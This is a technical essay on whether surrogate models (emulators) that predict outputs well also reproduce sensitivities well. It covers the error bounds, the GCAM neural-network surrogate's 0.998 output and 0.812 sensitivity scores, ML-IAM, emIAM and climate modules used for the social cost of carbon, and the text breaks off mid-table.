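# Do surrogates that predict outputs well also predict sensitivities well? Climate-economy emulators and the effect of training choices on AI safety metrics

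## Surrogates, sensitivities, and why a close fit can have the wrong slopes

A surrogate is a fast model fitted to a few runs of a slower one and used in its place. Climate researchers call it an emulator. People build surrogates because a good computer model of a complicated system is usually too slow to run as often as a study needs. *Using Derivative Information in the Statistical Analysis of Computer Models* (Stephenson, 2010) gives two examples from climate science. HadCM3, a full climate model from Britain's Hadley Centre, needed about a day on 16 supercomputer cores to simulate ten years. C-GOLDSTEIN, a much coarser model, simulated 4,000 years in an hour on one workstation core, but 10,000 such runs would still take more than a year.

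Integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy and land use to the climate, raise the same difficulty, as does training AI systems. A developer who wants to know how a different mix of training data would change a system's behaviour has to pay for another training run to find out. Some researchers therefore fit simple formulas to a few small runs and use them to predict the effect.

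Researchers everywhere build surrogates in much the same way. They pick a set of input settings, run the expensive model at each, and fit a flexible function to the results, such as a polynomial, a neural network or a Gaussian process (a method that treats the unknown function as random and returns a prediction with an error bar at every point). They then compare the surrogate's predictions with model runs not used in the fitting. The surrogate's output fit is how closely its predictions match those runs.

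A sensitivity is how much an output changes when one input changes. For a small change, it is the slope, or partial derivative. Sensitivity fit is how closely the surrogate's sensitivities match those of the expensive model, and it gets less attention than output fit. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) complain in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* that standard workflows choose a surrogate on predictive accuracy alone. A surrogate can match outputs well but sensitivities less well. For instance, a neural-network surrogate of the integrated assessment model GCAM scored 0.998 on outputs and 0.812 on sensitivities.

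A surrogate with small output errors can be good enough for forecasting but not for deciding whether to change a setting. Suppose a compute-intensive model puts a country's emissions at 300 million tonnes a year, and a surrogate is within 3 million tonnes of it at every setting. That is accurate enough for a forecast. But suppose the finance ministry wants to know the effect of raising the carbon tax by $5, and the true answer is a cut of 2 million tonnes. If the surrogate is 3 million too high at the old tax and 3 million too low at the new one, it predicts a cut of 8 million. If the errors are reversed, it predicts a rise of 4 million. If it is 3 million too high at both, the errors cancel and it predicts the cut correctly. Anyone who can change a setting, including an AI developer deciding whether to add safety examples to the training data, needs to know whether the surrogate's error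 changes with the setting, and they can't tell this from the size of the error alone.

### Measuring fit and sensitivity

The usual score for output fit is R². For test runs with true values yᵢ, predictions ŷᵢ and mean true value ȳ,

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 1.1, 2 and 2.9, R² is 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate that always predicts the mean. The denominator is the spread of the true outputs, so R² goes up when the test runs cover a wider range, even if the errors stay the same size. The same formula can score how well a surrogate predicts sensitivities, with slopes in place of values.

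Somebody first has to obtain the true slopes, though. When no formula for them exists, the simplest way is a finite difference: run the expensive model at two nearby settings and divide the change in output by the change in input,

[f(x + h) − f(x)] / h

For y = x² at x = 1 with h = 0.1, the one-sided step [f(x + h) − f(x)] / h gives 2.1, against a true slope of 2. Stephenson traces the error to the function's curvature: it is roughly h/2 times the second derivative, here 0.1. Stepping both ways, [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h, removes that term and gives exactly 2 in this case. With p inputs, the slopes at a single point take p + 1 runs for one-sided steps and about twice that for two-sided ones. The step size also matters, because curvature makes large steps inaccurate and rounding error does the same to tiny ones. On C-GOLDSTEIN, a single fixed step for one input gave "wildly inaccurate derivatives"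 in parts of the input range.

Even reference slopes can be in doubt. Stephenson checked finite differences on C-GOLDSTEIN against an adjoint, a version of the program that computes derivatives alongside the normal output. For 11 of 12 inputs, the two methods agreed well once the simulated climate had settled. For the ocean drag coefficient, they disagreed in sign and by several orders of magnitude, and further investigation did not reveal the cause. An adjoint run took about 18 hours and an ordinary run took one, so one-sided differences for all 12 inputs, which require 13 ordinary runs, would have taken less time.

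Slopes vary from place to place, and comparing the importance of inputs calls for some kind of average. The derivative-based global sensitivity measure (DGSM) is the mean squared slope over the input range:

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]

For y = 3x it is 9. Squaring stops upward and downward slopes from cancelling.

A Sobol index works from variance instead. It is the share of the output's variance that is due to one input when all the inputs vary at random. The first-order index counts the input's effect alone, and the total index adds its interactions with other inputs:

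Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Sᵢᵗᵒᵗ = 1 − Var(E[y | all inputs but xᵢ]) / Var(y)

If y = 2x₁ + x₂ and the inputs are independent with equal variance, the indices are 4/5 for x₁ and 1/5 for x₂. If y = x₁x₂ and both inputs average zero, each first-order index is 0 and each total index is 1, because all of the variance in y comes from their interaction.

*Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) surveys the links between the two measures. For independent inputs distributed uniformly over [0,1] and an output with variance V, an input's total index can never exceed νᵢ/(π²V), where νᵢ is its DGSM. With y = x, where ν = 1 and V = 1/12, this bound is 1.22 and the true index is 1. An input with a small enough DGSM is therefore safe to discard. A large DGSM is harder to interpret, and Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two measures can rank inputs very differently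 in highly non-linear models. In y = x₁ + 0.05 sin(40πx₂), for example, the DGSM of x₂ is about 20 times that of x₁, yet x₂ accounts for only 1.5% of the variance. A small change in x₂ can move y much more than the same change in x₁, but over its whole range x₂ only makes y oscillate by ±0.05. Both measures are called "sensitivity", so it is worth checking which one a study has used.

### Three small examples

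Suppose the true function is y = x for x between 0 and 1, and the surrogate adds a small ripple, giving x + 0.01 sin(40πx). The mean squared error is 0.00005 and the variance of the true function is 1/12, so R² is about 0.9994. The true slope is 1 everywhere, but the surrogate's slope is 1 + 0.4π cos(40πx), which ranges from about −0.26 to 2.26 and has the wrong sign over a fifth of the interval. The surrogate's DGSM, the mean squared slope, is 1.79 instead of 1. The ripple is zero at 41 points (0, 0.025, 0.05 and so on), so a researcher who ran the original model only at those settings would find no error in the surrogate.

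A surrogate that estimates the effects of small changes poorly may still estimate the effects of large ones well. If x changes by half its range, the ripple can shift the surrogate's answer by at most 0.02, or 4% of the true change. If x changes by only 0.01, the error can be larger than the true change.

A surrogate can also fit closely while missing a weak input entirely. Suppose the truth is y = x₁ + 0.03x₂, where the inputs are independent with mean zero and equal variance, and the surrogate is just x₁. The missing term accounts for 0.0009/1.0009 of the variance, so R² is about 0.999, but the surrogate's slope in x₂ is zero instead of 0.03. If x₁ is economic growth, which nobody sets, and x₂ is a tax, the ministry can't use the surrogate to answer its one question, which is how changing the tax would affect y.

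The best possible surrogate that leaves out an input has an R² of exactly one minus that input's total Sobol index. A surrogate with an R² of 0.999 could therefore have left out any input whose total index is below 0.001, even if that input matters to someone who controls it.

Sobol indices estimated from a close-fitting surrogate are fairly reliable, because they depend on the variance of the output and not on its slopes. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) bounds the error in the estimated indices in terms of the surrogate's quality. But in the example, the surrogate gives x₂ an index of 0 instead of 0.0009. Although this error is negligible as a share of the variance, it wrongly suggests that x₂ has no effect.

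A surrogate can also predict outputs badly and still have the right slopes. If x + 0.5 is the surrogate for y = x on [0,1], R² is 1 − 0.25/(1/12) = −2, far worse than predicting the mean, but every slope is exact. A surrogate with a wrong baseline would fail any ordinary test of output fit, yet the ministry could still use it to answer its question.

Real surrogates show the gap too. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026) describes a search for short equations that approximate a cosmology surrogate, which predicts how intergalactic gas absorbs light from distant quasars. The equation for the parameter governing feedback from active galactic nuclei had a mean value error of 0.38%, the fourth smallest in the set. Its slope error was 0.771, about three times the paper's limit of 0.25 for faithful slopes, even though the search penalised slope errors as well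 as value errors. The added penalty did bring the slopes within the limit for most of the other parameters.

In contrast, *Differentiable emulation for high-dimensional Bayesian calibration of nuclear reaction models* (2026) reports a surrogate whose slopes with respect to four parameters differed from two-sided finite differences of the original solver by 3.9% to 4.7%. This surrogate uses a reduced basis, which means it builds the solution from a small set of components instead of fitting a general-purpose curve to the outputs, and this probably helps. The paper compared the slopes at only one parameter setting, the best estimate after calibration, so it doesn't show how accurate they are elsewhere.

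Part of the problem is that the surrogate's form determines whatever the data leave open. Saves and colleagues describe surrogates of different types that predict equally well but attribute the output to quite different inputs, which they call the Rashōmon effect. They propose comparing the explanations from several surrogates and distrusting any surrogate that disagrees with the rest. This takes little computation because it needs no new runs of the original model. But the check is limited, because several surrogates fitted to the same sparse runs could all miss the same weak input.

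A straight line is the simplest example of a functional form that constrains the slope, since its slope is the same everywhere. Liu and Li (2022), in *Optimal plug-in Gaussian processes for modelling derivatives*, analysed 130 years of global tide-gauge records. A least-squares line fitted to the records since 1900 gives a constant sea-level rise of 1.7 mm a year. Their Gaussian process, whose slope can vary, gives a rate that increases from 1.28 mm a year in 1880 to 1.82 in 2010.

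### When a close fit does limit the slope error

The ripple made the slopes wrong because it bent sharply. If the error cannot bend sharply, a small error in values implies a small error in slopes, and a Taylor expansion gives a bound on the slope error.

Write e(x) for the surrogate minus the truth. Suppose e is never larger than ε in size and its second derivative is never larger than M. Pick a point x and a window of length h around it, running from a to b. Expanding e from x to each end of the window and subtracting gives

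e(b) − e(a) = h·e′(x) + r

where the remainder r is at most Mh²/2 in size. The left-hand side is at most 2ε, because e is at most ε at either end. Dividing by h,

|e′(x)| ≤ 2ε/h + Mh/2

A longer window shrinks the 2ε/h term, which comes from the error in values, and enlarges the other, which comes from curvature. The best compromise is h = 2√(ε/M). Both terms then equal √(εM), and so

|e′(x)| ≤ 2√(εM)

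The input range must be at least 2√(ε/M) long for a window of that size to fit. This result is a case of the Landau–Kolmogorov inequality. For the rippled surrogate, ε is 0.01 and M is about 158, which gives a bound of 2.5 on the slope error. The largest slope error is actually 1.26.

Because the bound on slope error scales with the square root of the value error, a surrogate with the same M needs a hundred times less error in its values to guarantee ten times less error in its slopes. A bigger obstacle is that M is rarely known. M is a ceiling, over the whole window, on the curvature of the difference between the surrogate and the full model. The surrogate's curvature is easy to compute, but estimating the full model's would take even more runs than estimating the slopes that the surrogate was supposed to supply. Estimating a second derivative by finite differences also means dividing by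 h², which amplifies any noise in the outputs. A few spot checks can't establish M, because the curvature may be higher elsewhere in the window.

For some computationally demanding models, M is too large for the bound to be useful. In an economic model, a technology may suddenly become competitive at a certain carbon price, so the slope of the output changes almost abruptly. Stephenson found apparent discontinuities in C-GOLDSTEIN's surface air temperature, and at a true discontinuity M is infinite, so the bound no longer applies.

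R² is also weaker information than ε, because it averages squared errors over test points, and a narrow spike between those points may hardly affect it. Liu and Li state the general result that taking the slope at a point is not a bounded operation on functions whose size is measured by their mean square. This means that no score like R², however high, limits the slope error without an assumption about smoothness. Changing the ripple to 0.01 sin(400πx) leaves R² at 0.9994 but raises the slope error to 12.6.

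### How much more data slopes need

The bound takes the fit as given. We can also compare how fast the errors in the predicted outputs and in the slopes shrink as runs accumulate. Statisticians have a standard result for these rates when the data are noisy, as they usually are in AI training, where repeating a run with different random numbers gives a somewhat different result.

Let n be the number of runs, d the number of inputs, and α the smoothness of the true function, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The best achievable error then shrinks as

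n^(−α/(2α+d)) for values

n^(−(α−1)/(2α+d)) for first derivatives

These are minimax rates: no method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions of that smoothness. Slope error falls more slowly because differentiation multiplies the amplitude of each ripple in the error by its frequency, and limited data determine fine ripples poorly. With α = 2 and one input, value error falls as n^(−2/5) and slope error as n^(−1/5), so halving the value error takes about 5.7 times as much data, while halving the slope error takes 32 times as much.

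| Smoothness α | Inputs d | Data needed to halve the value error | Data needed to halve the slope error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| 4 | 1 | 4.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 10 | 128 times | 16,384 times |
| 4 | 10 | 23 times | 64 times |

The third row is discouraging because ten inputs is a modest number for an integrated assessment model or a training run, and with that many inputs a general-purpose fit to a function with only two derivatives is very unlikely to have accurate slopes. Surrogates that work in such settings work because the true function is smoother or simpler than the worst case, or because the surrogate's form reflects something true about that function.

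Many simulators are deterministic, with no noise in their outputs, so a surrogate's errors shrink faster than these rates imply, but its slope errors still shrink more slowly than its value errors. For example, suppose a surrogate joins runs at spacing h with straight lines. If the true function's second derivative is at most M in magnitude, the surrogate's values are off by at most Mh²/8 and its slopes by at most Mh/2. Halving the spacing therefore divides the bound on the value error by four but the bound on the slope error by only two.

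The placement of runs matters as well as their number. The classic method adds each new run where it most reduces the overall uncertainty of the predictions. In *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2026) point out that this does not directly target Sobol indices or DGSM. A Gaussian process has a formula for the probability distribution of its slopes, given the runs so far, and they use it to choose the runs that are most informative about the slopes.

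### Whether tuning for values spoils the slopes

Every method of this kind has a setting that controls how smooth the fitted curve is, and researchers normally choose it to predict values well. Because differentiation magnifies ripples, a curve that is smooth enough for predicting values may still have too much ripple for predicting slopes. This is true of two popular methods, smoothing splines and local polynomial regression, for which the best setting depends on whether the goal is to estimate the function or its derivative.

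For kernel ridge regression it is not. This method picks the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²

where ‖f‖ measures how rough f is, according to a chosen kernel, and a larger λ gives a smoother curve. The "plug-in" estimate of the slope is simply the derivative of the fitted f. Liu and Li (2020), in *On the Estimation of Derivatives Using Plug-in KRR Estimators*, proved that a single choice, λ proportional to (log n/n)^(2α/(2α+1)), gives an error in the k-th derivative of order

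(log n/n)^((α−k)/(2α+1))

Setting k = 0 gives the rate for values, and k = 1 gives the rate for slopes. Apart from the logarithmic factor, both match the best possible rates, which Liu and Li credit to Stone (1982). Their later paper extends the result to Gaussian processes, which had a reputation for poor derivatives. It covers the common practice of choosing λ automatically by maximising the probability of the observed data under the model.

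Both optimality results hold only under narrow conditions. They cover one input, drawn uniformly from [0,1], and functions defined through their Fourier series, which in effect makes them periodic. The noise must be Gaussian or have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The kernel must match the smoothness of the true function, or be at least as smooth if tuning is automatic. For first derivatives, the true function's smoothness α must be above 3/2 in the kernel-regression theorem, and above 5/2 in the Gaussian-process theorem with λ set from a known α. Liu and Li also give error bounds that apply to several inputs and to noise-free data, but they don't prove that the resulting rates are the best possible. An integrated assessment model with many inputs and sharp bends is far from meeting these assumptions. The theorems do remove one reason to distrust slopes from a well-tuned Gaussian process,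 but the slower rate and the factor of 32 still apply.

They also describe what happens as the number of samples grows large, and Liu and Li's own simulations show that with fewer samples, methods with similar errors on values can have quite different errors on slopes. They drew noisy samples from a known smooth function of one input, fitted several kinds of curve, and averaged the errors over 100 repetitions. With 1,000 samples, the root-mean-square errors on values were all 0.02 or 0.03. The errors on slopes ranged from 0.15 for a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel to 0.33 for B-splines (polynomial pieces joined at points called knots), although these two methods had the same value error to two decimal places.

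B-splines also have a proven plug-in property, so nothing in the theory suggested that their slopes would be poor. A few very bad repetitions account for part of the gap, and the median slope error for B-splines was 0.24. Liu and Li attribute the poor slopes largely to the number of knots. They chose that number by cross-validation, leaving out one sample at a time and checking how well the curve predicted its value. They conclude that a different way of choosing it seems necessary when the goal is to estimate the slope.

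## A neural-network surrogate of the GCAM model: 0.998 on outputs, 0.812 on sensitivities

A curve tuned only to predict values can have poor slopes, as Liu and Li's B-splines did, and researchers usually train neural networks on values alone. In *Emulating the Global Change Analysis Model with Deep Learning*, Holmes, Jensen and colleagues (2024) measured how well a neural network reproduces both the values and the slopes of the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM). GCAM is an integrated assessment model, developed at the Joint Global Change Research Institute in Maryland, that divides the world into 32 regions. It runs to 2100 in five-year steps, calculating energy, land and water use at each step from the previous state and the current assumptions. In *ML-IAM v1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite an expert survey in which a single GCAM scenario takes half an hour to eight hours to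 run.

In *Uncertainty exploration with GCAM*, a set of slides from the same project, Snyder, Hutchinson and colleagues worry that studies of GCAM may miss important outcomes because of how they sample its inputs. The team wanted to know how fast each output changes with each input so they could see which inputs drive the model and where extra runs would be most useful.

An earlier study by Woodard and colleagues took 12 inputs relevant to the growth of wind and solar power and ran every combination of a high and a low value for each, for a total of 2¹², or 4,096, runs. These runs show the effect of moving an input from one end of its range to the other, but they don't determine the slopes in between because none of them used intermediate values.

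### The experiment

Holmes and colleagues kept the 12 inputs but sampled between the earlier values, using 4,096 runs chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each input's range into equal slices and draws a value from every slice. Nine of the inputs are continuous. The other three take only discrete values, so the outputs have no slope with respect to them. Each run produces 44 quantities for 32 regions and 16 time steps, or 22,528 numbers.

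The surrogate is a four-layer neural network with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Training minimised only the squared error in the network's outputs, although networks can also be trained on slopes directly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant within each piece and jumps at the joins, where the curvature-based bound on slope error no longer applies.

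To estimate the true slopes, the team made a separate set of 4,000 GCAM runs designed for finite differences, almost as many runs as the surrogate needed. One-sided steps in the nine continuous inputs take ten runs per point, so 4,000 runs are enough for 400 points. At the survey's run times, these runs would occupy a single machine for between 83 days and 3.7 years, which helps explain why so few surrogates come with a test of their slopes.

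Holmes and colleagues measured sensitivity with the DGSM, the average squared slope, rescaled by the spread of the input and output. They then compared GCAM's values with the network's. The median R² was 0.998 on outputs, and the R² on sensitivities was 0.812. These correspond to typical errors of about 4.5% and 43% of the standard deviation of the true values.

The surrogate's score of 0.812 probably reflects errors in some of the larger sensitivities. A surrogate can fit outputs closely and still miss the effects of weak inputs, but replacing a tiny sensitivity with zero adds almost nothing to the squared error, so those misses would not lower the score this far.

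### What averaging hides

Holmes and colleagues also averaged the sensitivities over regions, years or quantities before comparing them. R² then rose to between 0.989 and 0.995.

Averaging over regions lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors in the 32 regions were independent, averaging would divide their variance by 32. If the spread of the true values stayed the same, R² would rise from 0.812 to 1 − 0.188/32, or 0.994. In practice, averaging also narrows that spread, which lowers R², so this calculation is only a rough guide. It does show that an averaged R² of 0.99 is compatible with large errors in individual regions.

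Suppose battery prices affect wind power equally in India and Brazil, but a surrogate predicts twice the true sensitivity for India and zero for Brazil. Its average over the two countries is correct, but either country's energy ministry would get the wrong sensitivity. The averaged score is the relevant one for someone asking which of the 12 inputs matters most worldwide.

### How far the two scores can be compared

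The team calculated the two scores differently, so the drop from 0.998 to 0.812 may not be due only to sensitivities being harder to predict than outputs. The 0.998 is the median of the R² values for individual outputs. Half of the 22,528 outputs scored lower, and the median doesn't show how much lower. The 0.812 is a single R² over all the sensitivities pooled together, so a few very bad predictions can lower it.

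Pooling can also make a surrogate look more accurate than it is. When some true values are much larger than others, a surrogate can raise its pooled score just by predicting which ones are large. Shin and colleagues fitted a simple linear surrogate for comparison. On one group of global trajectories its pooled R² was 0.67, a score dominated by the outputs with the largest values. The average R² across the separate outputs was only 0.31, and the scores for coal and gas were below zero.

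DGSM squares the slopes, so it can't detect errors in their signs. A surrogate that reversed the direction of every effect would have a perfect DGSM. So would one whose slope was 0 over half the range and √2 (about 1.41) over the other half when the true slope was 1 throughout, because the squares, 0 and 2, average to 1. Squaring also roughly doubles small percentage errors, so a slope that is 10% too steep gives a DGSM that is 21% too high. The sizes of the slopes may therefore be somewhat more accurate than 0.812 suggests.

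Then there is the rescaling. To compare sensitivities across inputs and outputs with different units, one can multiply the mean squared slope by the squared ratio of their standard deviations:

E[(∂f/∂x)²] · (σₓ/σᵧ)²

For a linear model with independent inputs this equals the Sobol index. The formula that Holmes and colleagues print leaves the ratio unsquared:

E[(∂f/∂x)²] · (σₓ/σᵧ)

A pooled R² for sensitivities depends on the units of each output. Recording an output in petajoules instead of exajoules multiplies its sensitivities by 1,000, so their squared errors count a million times as much.

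A small example shows how much this could matter. Take two outputs, A and B, and two inputs that each have a standard deviation of 1. Each output has correctly scaled sensitivities of 0.2 and 0.6. The surrogate gets both right for A but gives 0.4 and 0.4 for B, so the pooled R² is 0.5. Now apply the printed formula to the same surrogate, with A in units that give it a standard deviation of 100 and B in units that give it 1. The errors in B become negligible and R² rises above 0.9999. If the two standard deviations are swapped, R² is 0.66.

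The printed formula may be a misprint of the one the team computed. It would also be harmless if the inputs and outputs had already been scaled to the same standard deviation, because the ratio of their standard deviations would then be 1. Otherwise, 0.812 could mostly reflect the few quantities with the largest values, and the properly scaled figure could be higher or lower.

Some of the disagreement may also come from errors in the reference slopes. GCAM finds market prices by repeated approximation, and a finite difference divides any leftover error by the step size. Recomputing some of the slopes with a different step size would show how large this effect is.

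A cleaner comparison would evaluate slopes the way the team evaluated outputs. For each of the 202,752 pairs of one output and one continuous input, it would compute an R² between GCAM's signed slopes and the network's across the test points. It would then report the median and the worst tenth of those R² values. The existing 4,000 runs might be enough for this.

### Is 0.812 good?

Holmes and colleagues call the agreement between the sensitivities good, and there is a fair case for this. The network was not trained on sensitivities, the score covers individual regions, years and quantities, and the averaged sensitivities match closely. If the surrogate is used to choose which inputs to study with more GCAM runs, a mistake wastes some computing time, and the team can correct it using the results of those runs.

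An R² of 0.812 doesn't support the slides' stronger claim that the surrogate "features the same sensitivities as GCAM". The DGSM averages over the input range, so the slopes at any one setting are probably even less accurate. A government that wants to know whether cheaper solar panels would raise or lower its water use in 2050 needs a signed slope for one region, one year and one quantity, and no published score covers such slopes.

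The slides also report that 800 runs, rather than about 4,000, are enough to train the surrogate, and that the best training set mixes runs at the extremes with runs from the interior. But estimating slopes takes more runs than estimating values, so 800 may be too few for sensitivities. The slides give no sensitivity score for the smaller set.

In 2026, Shin and colleagues published a journal version of the GCAM surrogate, which they call GCAMnet. They report a median R² above 0.99 for the same 12 inputs and 44 quantities. This score again measures output accuracy, so 0.812 remains the figure to use for the surrogate's sensitivities.

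### ML-IAM: learning from published scenarios

The GCAM surrogate depended on thousands of model runs produced specifically for it. Shin and colleagues built their surrogate, ML-IAM, from scenarios that other researchers had already published in the database compiled for the 2022 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). After discarding records with too little information, they had 1,120 scenarios from 15 families of integrated assessment models, divided into 23,462 regional series. ML-IAM's 42 inputs include GDP, population, the carbon price and the costs of different power plants. It also receives the region and the model family, and it predicts six kinds of primary energy and three greenhouse gases.

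The team trained three versions. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had an average R² of 0.975. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order, averaged 0.971, and a Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), which predicts many time steps at once, averaged 0.985.

These scores are for regional series left out of training and tuning, but 98% of the test scenarios had another region in the training or tuning data. Shin and colleagues say the next test is to hold out whole scenarios. Results for the GCAM family were much weaker, at 0.75 to 0.81, because only 24 of its 186 scenarios reported enough inputs to pass the filter. Even those 24 lacked most of the techno-economic inputs.

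Shin and colleagues did not compare any sensitivity with the original models. To explain the surrogate they used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction's distance from the average prediction among the inputs. In a linear model with independent inputs, the share of input i is

bᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where bᵢ is the slope and x̄ᵢ the input's average. A steep slope on an input that hardly varies therefore gets little credit. More importantly, SHAP divides up the surrogate's prediction. If the surrogate has learned the wrong response to a carbon price, SHAP will faithfully describe the wrong response.

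The three versions at least let us check one surrogate against another. They agree on the most important input for some outputs but not for others, leaving aside the previous output values that XGBoost also uses.

| Output | R², XGBoost | R², LSTM | R², TFT | Most important input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.967 | 0.973 | 0.984 | Carbon price in all three |
| Coal | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.976 | Carbon price in all three |
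| Oil | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.988 | Carbon price in all three |
| Gas | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.989 | Differs |
| Nuclear | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.980 | Differs |
| Methane | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.986 | Differs |
| Nitrous oxide | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.992 | Differs |

For methane, the three versions have R² scores within 0.003 of one another, but they differ on whether the carbon price, GDP or population matters most. This is the Rashōmon effect that Saves and colleagues describe, although part of the difference may arise because SHAP is computed differently for trees and networks. Agreement among the versions wouldn't prove a ranking correct, because all three were trained on the same scenarios.

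Scenario databases also make it harder to separate the effects of individual inputs. A high carbon price tends to come with a strict climate target and with the habits of whichever team ran the scenario, whereas in a designed set of runs each input varies independently. In the LSTM, and to a lesser extent the TFT, some of the most important inputs were markers showing that a variable was missing. Because reporting habits vary mainly by model family, these markers indicate which family a scenario came from. The family helps predict outputs, but it is not a policy choice.

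Shin and colleagues are careful to describe SHAP values as associations and the patterns as suggestive. In the public review of *ML-IAM v1.0*, an anonymous referee had complained that they read too much into SHAP in an earlier draft. The referee recommended sensitivity analysis or partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies. Even these would describe only the surrogate unless someone compared them with the original models.

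The question matters because people can already use ML-IAM to study sensitivities. Visitors to its website can change the carbon price, technology costs, population or GDP and see the new predictions within seconds. Shin and colleagues also list among its applications experiments that vary one input and hold the rest fixed. Their R² scores give little assurance that the predicted sensitivities are right. A partial check, which would need no new runs, is to compare pairs of scenarios in which the same model faced a looser and a tighter carbon budget and see whether the surrogate predicts the difference in emissions. This would test the response to a whole climate policy, although it couldn't isolate the effect of the carbon price.

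### emIAM: fitting the response to a carbon price

Another approach is to make the sensitivity of interest the thing one fits. Xiong, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *emIAM v1.0*, built surrogates of ten integrated assessment models from marginal abatement cost curves. Such a curve gives the carbon price at which a model cuts emissions by a given fraction of what they would otherwise have been. For each model and gas, Xiong and colleagues fitted

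f(x) = axᵇ + cxᵈ

where x is the fraction cut and f(x) is the price in dollars per tonne. A value of x above 1 means that the world removes more carbon dioxide than it emits.

The slope of the curve then gives the response to a price change. For the model AIM, the fitted values for carbon dioxide are a = 182.14, b = 1.27, c = 8.68 and d = 19.71. A 50% cut in emissions corresponds to a price of about $76, and raising the price by $10 from there cuts emissions by roughly another 5 percentage points. A 100% cut corresponds to a price of $191, where another $10 adds only about 2.5 points. Readers can check the curve against the original model's prices and emissions, which is much harder to do for a slope inside a neural network.

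This simplicity has drawbacks. The curve is the same in every year, treats each gas and region as independent of the others, and covers only one input. Xiong and colleagues did examine another kind of change in the energy model GET, which they could run themselves. They ran it under 22 carbon-price paths for each of eight sets of available technologies and fitted a curve to each set. The curve without nuclear power was close to the standard one, so nuclear power has little effect on the cost of cutting emissions in that model. This sensitivity comes from running GET itself with and without nuclear power.

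To validate the curves, Xiong and colleagues joined them to a simple climate model and asked it for the cheapest way to meet a target. They then compared the resulting emissions with those of the original models in four tests:

- The first fixed total emissions of each gas over the century.
- The second fixed the temperature in 2100 and worked out one gas at a time.
- The third did the same for carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide together.
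- The fourth added a limit on peak warming in mid-century.

They measured agreement using both ordinary correlation and Lin's concordance coefficient. If every reproduced figure were double the original, correlation would still be 1, but Lin's coefficient would be at most 0.8.

The surrogates generally reproduced carbon dioxide well. They did worse on methane and nitrous oxide, which they captured adequately only for some models, such as REMIND and WITCH. They fitted global emissions better than regional ones. IMAGE was difficult to fit throughout. A single curve for all years did not work well for POLES, because the relation between price and emissions shifts over time. The curves fit many models poorly in the near term, when existing power plants and slow technology growth limit how fast emissions can fall.

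Even the good results are weaker evidence than they look. Xiong and colleagues fitted the curves to the same scenarios they then tried to reproduce, so the tests don't measure output fit on unseen runs. They also removed outliers by hand, including four REMIND scenarios, most of them with very tight carbon budgets, and left these out of the validation too. The surrogate is therefore untested in some of the cases where the original models respond most sharply.

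The most revealing test used AIM, POLES and WITCH, for which Xiong and colleagues fitted new curves that could change over time. These curves matched the original models' prices and emissions cuts more closely, and when given the original carbon prices, they reproduced emissions better for all three models. This is close to a sensitivity test because it sets the price and checks how emissions respond, but it compares whole emission paths instead of the effect of a small price change.

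When they gave the surrogate only a carbon budget and had it calculate its own prices, with its usual limits on how fast emissions can change, the new curves did slightly worse for all three. The surrogate's prices differed from the original ones, and for AIM they were generally too low until mid-century, so emissions were already too high. The new curves correctly made early cuts more expensive, which raised emissions further. The old curves' error in early costs had partly offset the error in prices. A researcher who chose the curves that best reproduced emissions under a carbon budget would therefore have picked the ones that responded less accurately to a carbon price.

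## Simplified climate modules and the warming caused by one more tonne of carbon

Integrated assessment models that weigh the costs of climate change have to calculate how much warming a given path of emissions produces. Full climate models are too slow for this, so economists use a surrogate, a climate module of a few equations. Its carbon cycle turns emissions into a concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and its temperature equations turn that concentration into warming. The best-known module is the one in DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate.

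One of the main uses of such models is to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of all the future damage from emitting one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In standard economic models, it equals the best carbon tax. It is a marginal quantity, the slope of total discounted damage with respect to emissions. In DICE, a warming of Tₜ destroys a share ψTₜ² of output in year t. If output grows at a constant rate, then

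SCC = Σₜ dᵗ · Y₀ · 2ψTₜ · (ΔTₜ/ΔE)

Here Y₀ is today's economic output, d is the yearly growth-adjusted discount factor, and ΔTₜ/ΔE is the extra warming in year t per extra tonne emitted today. The climate module outputs the temperature path Tₜ, and ΔTₜ/ΔE is the sensitivity of that path to emissions.

### The pulse test

To measure ΔTₜ/ΔE, climate scientists take a finite difference between a model run with an extra pulse of carbon dioxide and one without it. The pulse is usually 100 billion tonnes of carbon, about ten years of fossil-fuel emissions, because the effect of a single tonne would be too small to distinguish from the simulated weather.

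Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues ran this test on six economic models in *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?* (2020; journal version 2021). The US government has used three of them, DICE, FUND and PAGE, to estimate the social cost of carbon. The others are smaller models by Golosov and colleagues, Gerlagh and Liski, and Lemoine and Rudik. As a benchmark, the team paired each of 16 carbon-cycle models with each of 16 models of the atmosphere and ocean, giving 256 combinations. The full models required too much computation to run, so the team used simple formulas fitted to each one. The benchmark therefore also consists of surrogates, although earlier studies had found that these formulas closely fit the full models' behaviour.

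The team gave every model the same equilibrium climate sensitivity, 3.1°C, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The models still differed greatly in how long they took to reach peak warming after the pulse.

| Model | Years from pulse to peak warming |
| --- | --- |
| Climate-science models | About 10 |
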